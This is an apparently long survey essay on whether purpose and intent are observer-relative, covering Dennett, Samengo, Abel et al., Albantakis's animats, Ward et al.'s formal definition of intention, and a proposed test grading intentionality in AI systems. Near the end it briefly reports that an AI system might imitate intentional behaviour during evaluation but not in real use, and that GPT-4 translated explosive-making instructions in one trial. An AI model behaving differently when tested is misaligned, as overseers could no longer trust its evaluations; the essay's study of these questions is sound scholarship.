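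Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, asked what would follow if Martians could predict people particle by particle, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. If beliefs and desires depend on who is predicting, people would seem to have none from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians could still miss a regularity that is there for anyone to find. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they could predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials, but fail to see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective matter.

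### Why Dennett denies that purposes are fictions

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made this idea more exact by asking when a pattern is really present in data. He printed six black-and-white pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and then adding different amounts of random error. Describing such a picture dot by dot always works and takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone thinks of it.

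Suppose that each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour. With the best possible code, listing the errors takes on average:

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent are wrong and about 730 if 25 per cent are. The rule for drawing the bars adds little to either figure, so using it saves many bits at 1 per cent and some at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent the errors alone take 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and the bars are no longer there in any useful sense. An observer can't avoid the test by calling a whole picture "F", because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long.

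Dennett then applied the test to a world whose physics is completely known, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It consists of a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours switched on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. Nothing else affects what happens. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, regaining their original shape every few steps, and in principle someone could use them to build an enormous computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or could get nearly the same result by working out the best move for White.

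The example counters the argument that purposes must be fictions because physics is complete. The physics of the grid is complete by construction, yet describing it in terms of chess still saves an enormous amount of work, whatever anyone's opinion. Astrology also offers elaborate patterns, but Dennett pointed out that nobody gets rich by betting on them. The argument does not show that the chess player wants to win in any sense beyond the success of this description. Someone who thinks that wanting requires a particular kind of inner state can accept every calculation and say that the grid only behaves as if it wanted to win.

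For Dennett, the observer matters most where two patterns fit the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot by using the bars and treating the rest as noise, while Brown has found some order in the noise and uses a more complicated rule. Both can make money, and Jones may make as much as Brown because he can calculate faster and place more bets. Two people can likewise attribute different beliefs and desires to a friend. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared these interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought the comparison too mild, because two interpretations can lead to different predictions about what the friend will do, and each will have its own failures to write off as noise. He held that if both predict equally well in the long run, no deeper fact settles which of them describes her real beliefs.

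### Samengo's argument from entropy

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, reached a stronger conclusion by considering what happens to information when a system reaches its goal. Goal-directed systems reach the same end from many starting points, so one cannot tell from the final state where the system started, and the system's entropy (the uncertainty about its state) falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so no isolated system can lose information in this way, and the information about the starting point must have gone somewhere else.

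A trolley is equally likely to start at any of four stops, numbered 0 to 3, on a track. A mechanism always brings it to stop 0 and records where it started.

| Trolley before | Record before | Trolley after | Record after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blank | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | blank | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | blank | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | blank | 0 | 3 |

With four equally likely positions, the trolley's entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, at the start. At the end it is log₂ 1, or zero. The record's entropy rises from zero to 2 bits. An observer who counts only the trolley as the system sees it reach stop 0 from every starting position and can call that its goal. An observer who counts the trolley and the record together finds four possible states at the start and four at the end, with an entropy of 2 bits throughout. Because these states don't converge, the combined system has no goal by Samengo's criterion.

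The mechanism also can't repeat the process without help. If someone moves the trolley to another unknown stop, the mechanism needs a blank record or has to erase the old one, and erasing sends the information into the surroundings as heat. Samengo concludes that a system that keeps reaching its goal must absorb order and expel disorder, and calls this metabolism in a broad sense, even for things that are not alive.

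Samengo uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so the gas ends up on the left however it started. An observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas wants to shrink, and accurately predict its behaviour. If the observer includes the demon's memory, which has accumulated information about the molecules, the total entropy stays the same and the gas's apparent purpose disappears. Samengo concludes that goal-directed behaviour does not exist until someone defines the variables in a way that creates goals.

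The part about information is sound, but falling entropy is a poor test for goals. Cups of coffee poured at many different temperatures all end up at room temperature, so the test counts room temperature as their goal. The test also misses some real purposes. A dealer who shuffles a new pack of cards starts with one known order and aims for an unpredictable one, which raises the entropy of the pack by up to 226 bits. A defender of the test could track only whether the pack is well shuffled, since the entropy of that variable falls as the answer always becomes "yes". But the defender would be choosing that variable because the goal was already known. Samengo accepts that observers don't see a purpose everywhere entropy falls, and suggests that they see one when doing so gives them good predictions with little effort. This makes the account depend mostly on Dennett's criterion.

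The trolley still goes to stop 0 from every starting point when an observer moves the boundary to include the record. The observer gets a different answer because they have asked about a different system, just as a teacher gets a different average height after adding another class. Once someone has specified the system and its variables, measurements can settle whether its entropy falls.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

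Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from boundaries to every condition for calling something an agent. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and take four conditions for it largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They argue that each condition requires an observer to make a choice that the system itself does not determine, and that these four choices together make up a reference frame.

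| Condition | What the observer chooses | Two possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| The system is distinct from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | Count a walker's stick as part of the walker, or as part of the surroundings |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causal variables to include | Include the person who sets a thermostat's dial, or leave them out |
| It has a goal | What counts as pursuing a goal | Say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C aims at 20°C, or that it has no aim |
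| It adapts to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | Count any change of action, or only a change in the rule that selects actions |

The argument is strongest for goals. Researchers who try to work out a system's goal from its behaviour often look for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. A reward of zero for every outcome fits anything a system does, because every possible behaviour maximises it. Researchers need a further principle to rule it out, such as a preference for simpler explanations, and different principles can give different goals. Intervening can narrow the possibilities, as moving the ship does for a torpedo. But an observer still has to decide which of the remaining goals to take seriously, which is one reason some people deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively.

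Since agency requires all four conditions and each depends on a choice, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame. They acknowledge that they have not defined a frame mathematically or formally proved their conclusion. The inference also has a gap, because different choices don't always change whether something counts as an agent. An observer can treat a cat's collar as part of the cat or not, and the cat hunts mice either way. To show that the cat's agency is relative in a way that matters, someone would have to find a defensible frame in which the cat is not an agent.

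The choice about adaptation seems to provide one. An observer can describe everything the cat does as the output of a fixed rule that takes its whole history as input, and then say that the cat never adapts because the rule never changes. But this is a bad standard, even if it is consistent, because by it nothing that obeys fixed laws could ever adapt. The thermostat is different, since reasonable people can disagree about what its actions and goals are. The argument therefore works best for borderline cases. The paper's supporting claims are suitably cautious, with phrases such as "nearly all" and "there exist cases", but its conclusion covers every system.

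Abel and colleagues could reply that they only meant that someone has to choose a standard before measuring anything. This is true, but the property being measured doesn't depend on the standard. People decide how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, but their decision doesn't change the hill's height. Similarly, people may need to agree on how flexible something must be to count as an agent, but a particular cat's flexibility is a fact about the cat.

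A property that is relative to a frame can still be objective within that frame. A car may be moving at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road and be stationary relative to the lorry beside it, and anyone with the right instruments can check both figures. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective and not of the system, so it could no longer be an objective feature. This goes too far, because agency could depend on a frame and still be objective in the way the car's speed is.

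Physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and some facts, such as whether two cars collide, are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for agency. They also leave open how to choose between frames, though they mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one possibility.

### How readily people see purposes

If observers supply purposes, they should sometimes attribute them to things that have none. The classic evidence that they do is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Heider and Simmel, psychologists at Smith College, made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. Three groups of female undergraduates each watched it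 twice.

The 34 women in the first group had to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. One wrote about a man who arranges to meet a girl and fights the rival she brings with her. Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36, to interpret the shapes as people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half said the triangles were men fighting over a woman. The third group, of 44, received the same instruction but saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The order of the movements also affected which shape seemed responsible for them, so a blow by the large triangle became a blow by the small one when the film ran in reverse.

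Only the first group shows what people do without prompting. Even for that group, written descriptions can't separate what viewers saw immediately from what they worked out afterwards, a limitation that *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* points out in studies of this type. Later researchers have therefore given viewers tasks with right and wrong answers.

Ji, Ward and Green (2023), in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, showed 81 people recordings of a disc, the "sheep", moving among 20 identical white discs. One of these was a "wolf" chasing the sheep, which viewers had to identify. In some recordings a computer had steered the wolf straight towards the sheep at every moment, and in others a person had steered it, trying to catch the sheep. Viewers were worse at finding the wolf that had a real intention behind it. They identified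 the person's wolf 27 per cent of the time and the computer's wolf 46 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 5 per cent.

In a second experiment, with 42 viewers and a computer-controlled sheep, Ji and colleagues compared three ways of chasing. The easiest wolf to spot was again the one that headed straight for the sheep, although in simulations it caught the sheep only 38 per cent of the time. The hardest to spot copied the sheep's movements until it got close, and it caught the sheep 99 per cent of the time. Viewers seem to have looked for movements that resemble chasing, which are not always the ones that catch the sheep. People also see interactions that aren't there. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes an experiment in which darts moved at random but always pointed at a disc, and viewers had the impression that the darts were interacting with it.

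There may be an evolutionary reason for such mistakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by the psychologist Justin Barrett that false alarms harm an animal less than missed threats do. An animal loses little by mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator, but the opposite mistake may kill it.

These experiments show how readily people attribute purposes, but not whether the attributions are true. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw purposes in pieces of cardboard, which nobody thinks wanted anything, and they would see purposes in the same way if they watched real people fight. The results also don't support the idea that purposes exist only in the viewer's mind. Ji and colleagues could score their viewers because they knew which disc a person had steered to catch the sheep, and that person had the intention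 whether or not any viewer noticed it.

### Purposes in the observers themselves

An observer who predicts what a cat will do in order to keep it away from the fish has a purpose too. If purposes exist only relative to an observer, this one seems to need a second observer, whose own purpose needs a third, and so on without end. If the first observer's purpose needs no other observer, then some purposes do not depend on being attributed from outside, which raises the question of whether the cat's could be one of them.

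Samengo describes purposeful agents as mental constructs of observers, but recognises the difficulty and concedes that people's experience of their own purposes is hard to deny. Samengo conjectures that the brain constructs a self in much the same way as it attributes purposes to other things, but admits to having no finished account of how this works. A defender could stop the regress by saying that the first attribution needed no purpose behind it. Natural selection could produce a brain that builds economical models of its surroundings without the brain aiming to, just as the homeostat reached a stable setting without aiming at one. Purposes would then have begun when such a brain first attributed them to something. But bacteria were swimming towards food long before there were brains, and it would follow that none of them did so in order to eat until an observer described them that way.

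Dennett can avoid this result because he thinks a pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it. He also argued that the Martians could not entirely do without the intentional stance, since beings who observe, predict and communicate have to apply it to themselves. But if a bacterium's purpose is a pattern that existed before any observer, the observer only chooses between patterns that fit equally well. Dennett's position is then close to the view that purpose is a pattern in behaviour, except that it tests for compression instead of plasticity and persistence.

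Neither version fits the way people know their own intentions. Someone who has just decided to write a book review usually knows this without predicting their own behaviour, and may not yet have done anything an observer could use to predict it.

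## The view that purpose and intent need inner states

If someone can have an intention before acting on it, the obvious explanation is that the intention is a state of the person that later helps cause the action. Some philosophers and psychologists extend this explanation to every purpose. They argue that two systems can behave alike while only one of them is guided by a goal of its own, so an investigator has to find out what goes on inside them.

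Portia spiders behave in a way that misleadingly suggests they plan their routes. A hunting Portia makes detours round obstacles, even when this means losing sight of its prey, and it appears to scan the ground carefully before setting off. According to Okasha, experiments have found a much simpler mechanism, in which the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines. A hiker who had studied a map could follow the same path, but only the hiker would take it because of a thought about where it led.

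Persistence and plasticity also describe human behaviour rather badly. People often pursue a goal for a few minutes and then do something else, or give up at the first difficulty. A man who goes upstairs to fetch his glasses but forgets them when the telephone rings still had a purpose on the stairs. Okasha thinks theorists count human action as purposeful because it comes from a mental representation of the goal, not because it looks like temperature regulation. Kagan and colleagues add that outside conditions can hide a system's capabilities. The best poker player at the table may lose because of the cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even if the body cannot carry out its intentions.

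### Goals as representations

The best-known version of this view is in *Teleology*, by the philosopher Woodfield (1976). Woodfield called theories of purpose externalist if they rely only on the outward form of behaviour, and internalist if they refer to processes inside the thing that behaves. His own theory was internalist. As Okasha summarises it, our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve something, and a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

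This view explains how a system can seek something that does not exist. A salmon swimming towards a dried-up stream may have a representation of the stream that directs its swimming.

We still need to explain how a physical state can represent a thing that isn't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's argument that a physical state cannot do this through a physical relation to the thing, since thoughts can be about objects that do not exist. A salmon, for example, cannot be two kilometres from a stream that no longer exists, because distance is a relation between two existing things. However, an architect's drawing is only ink on paper, and it can show a bridge that nobody ever builds. So physical things can represent what does not exist, but the example leaves open whether they can do so without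 people to interpret them.

A representation of a warm bath is also not yet a goal, because it could equally be a belief that the bath is warm. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* began much of the modern debate, distinguished the two with an example. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows, writing down what goes into it. As Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, if the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. A belief works like the detective's list and a goal like the shopper's.

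Ashby's thermostat has something resembling both lists. The capsule swells and shrinks to match the water, as the detective's list changes to match the basket. The control setting stays fixed, and the water changes to match it. A marble in a bowl has neither, so the representational view easily avoids the equilibrium problem. But it also excludes some processes that biologists have usually counted as goal-directed. If Romanovsky is right that no part of the body stores a target temperature, the human body's regulation of its temperature has no represented goal, although an electronic thermostat does.

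Ernest Nagel made a similar objection. A tadpole reliably develops into a frog, but Nagel saw no useful sense in which its genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha suggests widening the account. Cognitive scientists already attribute representations to parts of an organism that have no conscious thoughts, and some philosophers argue that genes represent the adult form. Okasha acknowledges that the claim about genes is more controversial, but he still considers a shared inner representation the most promising basis for treating goal-directedness as an objective feature of the world. If goal-directed processes turn out to share no such representation, he thinks we should conclude that they do not form a natural kind.

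### Two evolved creatures with the same score

In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Larissa Albantakis compared two simulated creatures that did equally well at a task but had different internal networks. The creatures live on a 16-by-36 grid where blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right. Each creature has at most two sensors that detect a block overhead, two motors for moving sideways, and four hidden elements in between. Its task is to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide.

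The networks started with no connections. Over 60,000 generations, the program introduced random mutations and favoured the creatures with the best scores. Thirteen of 50 runs produced creatures with perfect scores, and six of those 13 strains had feedback connections. Albantakis compared one network in which signals travelled only forwards, from the sensors towards the motors, with another in which hidden elements also affected each other.

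An observer can describe both creatures as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. This description always predicts which blocks they will catch, so Dennett's criterion would favour attributing the same goal to both. Albantakis asked whether the description corresponded to anything in the creatures themselves.

One way to find out is to measure how much information the hidden elements and motors carry about the blocks, beyond what the sensors currently register. In a similar task, even larger creatures with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis thought this measure unsuitable because an experimenter has to choose which features of the blocks to look for, and because finding information about them doesn't show that the creature uses it. This is also a problem for the representational view.

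Albantakis turned instead to integrated information theory, which its supporters developed mainly as a theory of consciousness. Its measure Φ is, roughly, how much information a system's present state carries about its own past and future that would be lost if the system were cut in two at its weakest point. Φ is above zero only if every part of the system both affects the rest and is affected by it. In a feedforward network, at least one part receives nothing from the others, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for the second creature's network as a whole, because nothing in the network affects the sensors and the motors affect nothing else in it. But its two hidden elements affect each other, and for that pair Φ is above zero.

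Albantakis concluded that only the second creature contains a causally autonomous entity, and that whether a goal means anything to a system depends on what the system is, not on what it does. She did not claim that the second creature has goals. She thought that having goals of its own would require an enormous number of mechanisms, and its integrated part has at most three, including the pair of elements acting together.

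The experiment supports the first half of the argument for inner states by showing that creatures with different wiring can earn perfect scores, though they need not have made identical movements, because more than one strategy can earn a perfect score. The second half, that the difference in wiring matters to whether a system can have goals, comes from integrated information theory, which is heavily disputed. Someone who rejects the theory can accept every result and regard the feedback connection as a convenient way of building memory. The theory also implies that two systems could behave identically in all circumstances while only one was a candidate for having goals. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task.

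But integration seems to have practical advantages. When the task was harder, with blocks of sizes 3 and 6 to catch and sizes 4 and 5 to avoid, the creatures evolved more integrated networks. Albantakis's explanation is that an integrated network can perform the same functions with fewer elements and connections. Complex behaviour may therefore be some evidence of integration in things that evolved with limited resources, but not in a machine whose designer could use as many parts as they liked.

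### What intent adds

Intent requires more than a represented goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a spider's goal-directed activity from intentional action, and both from involuntary or unconscious movements. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks the exact line between goals and intentions matters much less than the structure they share, but a court needs that line to decide between murder and an accident. In a clear case of intent, the agent usually foresees an outcome, acts because of it, and is committed to it in a way that organises later action.

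Because intent involves foresight, it depends on what the agent believes. In Chisholm's example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and is so agitated by his plan that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. If Louis had recognised his uncle and steered at him, the car might have moved in the same way.

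Anscombe used the question "Why?" to explain what it is to act because of an outcome. Someone who is asked why she is buying flour and eggs may answer that she is going to bake a cake, and this answer gives the intention with which she is buying them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe thought that intentional action depends on the agent knowing the answer. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads her book *Intention* as primarily an account of doing something on purpose.

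An intention can cause behaviour in the wrong way, so that the behaviour is not intentional. Suppose a man plans to signal to an accomplice by shaking, and the plan makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can say what the right sort of cause is without using the idea of intention again. This is a problem for any definition of intent as an inner state that causes behaviour.

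Michael Bratman's work concerns the third element, commitment. Someone can want to spend Friday in Edinburgh and also want to spend it in London, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing they can't do both. Once they decide on Edinburgh, they stop weighing up the two cities, look for a train and turn down invitations in London. Bratman holds that intentions resist reconsideration and serve as starting points for working out what else to do. This lets people decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think, and coordinate with others.

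Some of Anscombe's followers deny that an intention is an inner state. Michael Thompson holds that a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday has already embarked on visiting it, however little they have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this account. Someone who means to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning is no longer on that route, and it is hard to say what, other than their intention, still directs them towards it.

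### Intended effects and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give an example that separates what people intend from what they merely foresee. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he expected both. He may still deserve blame for destroying the car, and some legal standards treat a nearly certain side effect as indirectly intended.

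The formal definition asks what would have made the action unnecessary. Let a be the action the agent takes, a′ an alternative it could have taken, and o an outcome of a. The agent intends o if:

U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

Here U is the value the agent expects, given its own beliefs and preferences. In other words, the agent intended o if guaranteeing o would have made some other action at least as good. Suppose Bob values the payout at 20 units, the loss of the garage at −5, and his regret about Alice's car at −1.

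| Bob's choice | What is guaranteed | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Start the fire | Nothing | 20 − 5 − 1 = 14 |
| Do nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Do nothing | The insurance pays out | 20 |
| Do nothing | Alice loses her car | −1 |
| Do nothing | The garage burns down anyway, with the same results | 20 − 5 − 1 = 14 |

If the payout were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 20, which is more than 14, so Bob intended the payout. If the loss of the car were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth −1, so he did not intend that loss. He did intend the garage to burn down, because if it were going to burn anyway, he could save himself the trouble of lighting it. The definition therefore covers means as well as ends.

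Ward and colleagues also allow for agents with several reasons. Someone might give to charity because it helps people, impresses friends and reduces a tax bill, when no single reason would be enough. The full definition therefore tests sets of outcomes. It counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and contains no smaller set that also passes. Bob's payout and Alice's car would pass together, but the payout passes alone, so the car does not count as intended.

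The definition develops an earlier one from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. They acknowledged that whether an outcome counts as intended depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose that a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him, because only the collision is needed to stop the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intended his death.

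This seems to make intent depend on the observer again, since someone has to choose the variables. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable is appropriate if the bystander can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The right variables are then the ones that match the distinctions the bystander makes. This is a good reply for someone who thinks intent is an inner state, but it means that no one can use the mathematics to work out what a person intended without knowing how that person thinks.

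Neither definition covers commitment. Both deal with a single choice, and Ward and colleagues say they define the intention with which an agent acts, not an intention for the future. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that a 1990 definition by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque was more complicated, partly because it had to ensure that an agent stays committed to its plan.

### The thermostat and the homeostat

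The thermostat fails all three parts of the test for intent. It foresees nothing, since it responds to the current temperature. It doesn't turn on the gas in order to reach a future temperature, although the engineer chose its parts for that purpose. Its dial may stay at 37°C for years, but only because the thermostat can't reconsider the setting. An observer could draw up a table like Bob's for it, with a value for each temperature, and the formula would then return an intention to warm the bath, but the values would be the observer's. The definition works out an agent's intentions from its beliefs and preferences, and doesn't show that a system has beliefs or preferences.

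Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition that can be applied without knowing an agent's beliefs or preferences. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. They admit that this covers a very broad range of systems. The thermostat probably doesn't meet the definition, because its rule stays the same even though its actions change when someone else keeps the bath warm.

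The homeostat seems to meet the behavioural definition. When Ashby reversed a connection, the magnet ran past its limit and the switch moved to a new setting. If he had held the magnet within its limits by hand, the switch would not have moved. So guaranteeing the outcome changes the homeostat's rule, and by this definition it intended to keep its magnet within limits.

That result shows little about what goes on inside the homeostat. Ward and colleagues proved that behavioural and inner intent coincide if the agent always adopts the best available policy and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. The homeostat meets neither condition, because it stops at the first stable setting even if another would steady it faster, and before that it may switch from one failing setting to another. It has no expectation of what a setting will do until it has tried it, so it doesn't choose a setting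 because of what the setting will bring about.

The homeostat still differs from the thermostat in ways that may matter. Kagan and colleagues divide systems into those that only react, those that also use memory, and those that change their own rules as a result of their activity. They consider the third class necessary for agency but not sufficient. The homeostat appears to belong to this class, because its switches change how its magnets affect one another. The thermostat does not, but which of the other two classes it belongs to is less clear. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in the first class, where an observer should be able to work out the input from the output, but "heater on" is compatible with any temperature below the setting.

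The two machines may also differ in integration. All four magnets in the homeostat affect one another, so it would probably have Φ above zero. Inside the thermostat, effects run one way, from the capsule to the lever to the gas tap, and they return to the capsule only through the flame and the water. Any integrated system there would therefore include the bath. This fits Ashby's view that stability belongs to the whole, but it is odd to count a bath of water as part of an autonomous entity.

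### Grading intent in AI systems

Whether a system has intent has become a practical question in law, because an AI system may cause harm through a long series of actions that no person chose or foresaw. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) proposed the Functional Intentionality Test to measure how far an AI system behaves like something with intentions. Evaluators score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions, which Chiappetta and Mahari took from American case law and from philosophers including Bratman and Anscombe.

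| Dimension | What evaluators look for | Behaviour that scores 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping to a goal despite distractions | Robust pursuit of goals across different contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipating the consequences of actions | Reliable comparison of several possible futures |
| Volition | Starting tasks without instruction | Sustained self-directed activity |
| Temporal commitment | Keeping a plan through interruptions | Keeping it even when someone tries to disrupt it |
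| Coherence | Agreement between steps, explanations and actions | Consistency across different contexts |

The average of the five scores gives a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari put a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer at about 3.0. At that level, they would require the lawyer to approve important clauses and would limit the changes the system could make by itself. They suggest developers could lower a system's level by reducing its memory, how far it plans ahead, or its freedom to start tasks.

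Averaging is a poor way to combine these dimensions, because high scores on some can make up for the absence of another. A system that scored 4 on everything except temporal commitment, where it scored 0, would average 3.2 and reach level 3. Yet on Bratman's account, a system that abandons every task immediately has no intentions. A small difference in scores can also change a system's level. If the contract system lost one point on one dimension, its average would fall to 2.8, which is level 2.

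Chiappetta and Mahari describe their test as an unvalidated proposal and warn that a system might imitate intentional behaviour during an evaluation without behaving that way reliably in real use. They define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour and claim nothing about consciousness, so it would be unfair to criticise the test for failing to find a mind. But their scoring guide also refers to a system's internal workings. Its lowest score for purpose is for systems with "no goal representation", and volition involves a system's "own internal control processes". Evaluators who see only the behaviour have to infer whether a system has such representations and processes.

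Different designs can make that inference unreliable. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, found no standard definition of the term. Researchers apply it both to deliberative systems, which reason with internal representations of their surroundings, and to reactive systems, which respond by fixed rules. A behavioural test might give both kinds of system the same score if its range of tasks is narrow enough.

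### Can behaviour establish an inner state?

Well-chosen tests can help distinguish actions done for a goal from habits that look the same. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson devised one for rats that press a lever for food. An experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat, then gives it the lever again. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, while one that stops seems to have been pressing to get the food. Dickinson also required an animal to learn when a different action starts to produce the food. Okasha thinks this second condition is too strict, because an animal could act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn new connections between actions and rewards.

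Ward and colleagues discuss a similar result with programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game where the player tries to reach a coin. One program was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and continued to the end. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. Both would have done well on the original levels, so only moving the coin showed that they were pursuing different things.

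Such tests can also give the wrong answer. Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. When asked about taking aspirin for a possible heart attack, it told the user to call for help and not to self-treat, but it recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. The change suggests it had intended to get help for the user. In another trial, it translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the same reasoning, it had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, but it more likely refused because the added sentence made the request look more suspicious.

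Behaviourists can use the successful tests to support their own position. Evidence about the inner states of rats comes from what rats do, and people learn about one another's intentions by watching and listening. Nagel made this point against the claim that an internal program makes a process goal-directed. He argued that nobody can see the program, so people who correctly judge that a process has a goal must be relying on something else. If behaviour is the only evidence for inner states, it may seem simpler to define purpose by behaviour alone.

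Okasha replies that this confuses what a thing is with how people find out about it. Doctors can recognise measles by its rash, but measles is an infection, and someone can have the infection before the rash appears. Similarly, behaviour can be good evidence of a purpose without being the purpose. Inner states also explain why a rat stops pressing the lever when the food becomes unattractive, whereas a behavioural definition only describes the change.

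Sometimes there is evidence besides behaviour. Albantakis could examine every connection in her creatures, and Ashby knew how his homeostat worked because he had built it. But knowing the wiring is not enough to tell what any part of it represents. To say that an element stands for a small block, someone has to find out when it switches on and what the creature then does. Researchers who look for goals inside AI models face the same problem. Behaviour therefore helps to determine what an inner state represents, as behaviourists hold, even if they are wrong to leave inner states out.

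If purpose requires inner states, neuroscience might show that nobody acts with a purpose, by finding that nothing in the brain corresponds to a belief or a desire. The behavioural view avoids this risk. The ethologist David McFarland did not believe in mental representations, and Okasha reports that McFarland concluded that not even human behaviour is really goal-directed. Most people would sooner give up the view that purpose needs inner states than accept that people never act for a purpose, even when they go upstairs to fetch a pair of glasses.

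## The view that only self-maintaining or selected things have purposes

Some philosophers and biologists hold that a system has a purpose of its own only if the end matters to the system or helps to explain why the system is there. An electronic thermostat stores its target temperature, so in a weak sense it has an inner state that represents a goal. But it will last about as long whether or not the water reaches that temperature, and it is there only because somebody wanted warm water. A blackbird looking for worms, by contrast, will starve if it keeps failing, and blackbirds search as they do because earlier birds that searched that way left more young.

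Nahas discusses an older form of this idea in Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it. An organism seems to have an intrinsic one, because it grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity. Kant thought the difference was that an organism's parts depend on one another, each serving as both means and end. A tree's roots supply its leaves and the leaves feed the roots, whereas the blade of a knife does nothing to make or maintain the handle. Nahas also discusses a complaint by mid-twentieth-century continental philosophers that a goal has to originate in an agent and that cybernetics had left the agent out.

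The best argument for this view comes from malfunction. A diseased body may steadily hold the water in its blood at the wrong level, and calling this a failure requires a standard that the body's present behaviour does not supply. Bedau looks for this standard in what is good for the animal, Larry Wright and his successors in the history of its parts, and organisational theorists in what the animal needs to keep existing.

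### An end that is good for something

After his series of pendulums, Bedau tried adding value to a marble in a bowl instead of adding complexity. He imagined a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl, and which keeps upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom. He also imagined people who put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but it now has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau's reason is that the creature and the people benefit from what the marble does. Making the system larger or more complicated would not have been enough to give it goals, because a solar system with many moons, rings and comets can contain simple equilibrium systems and still have none.

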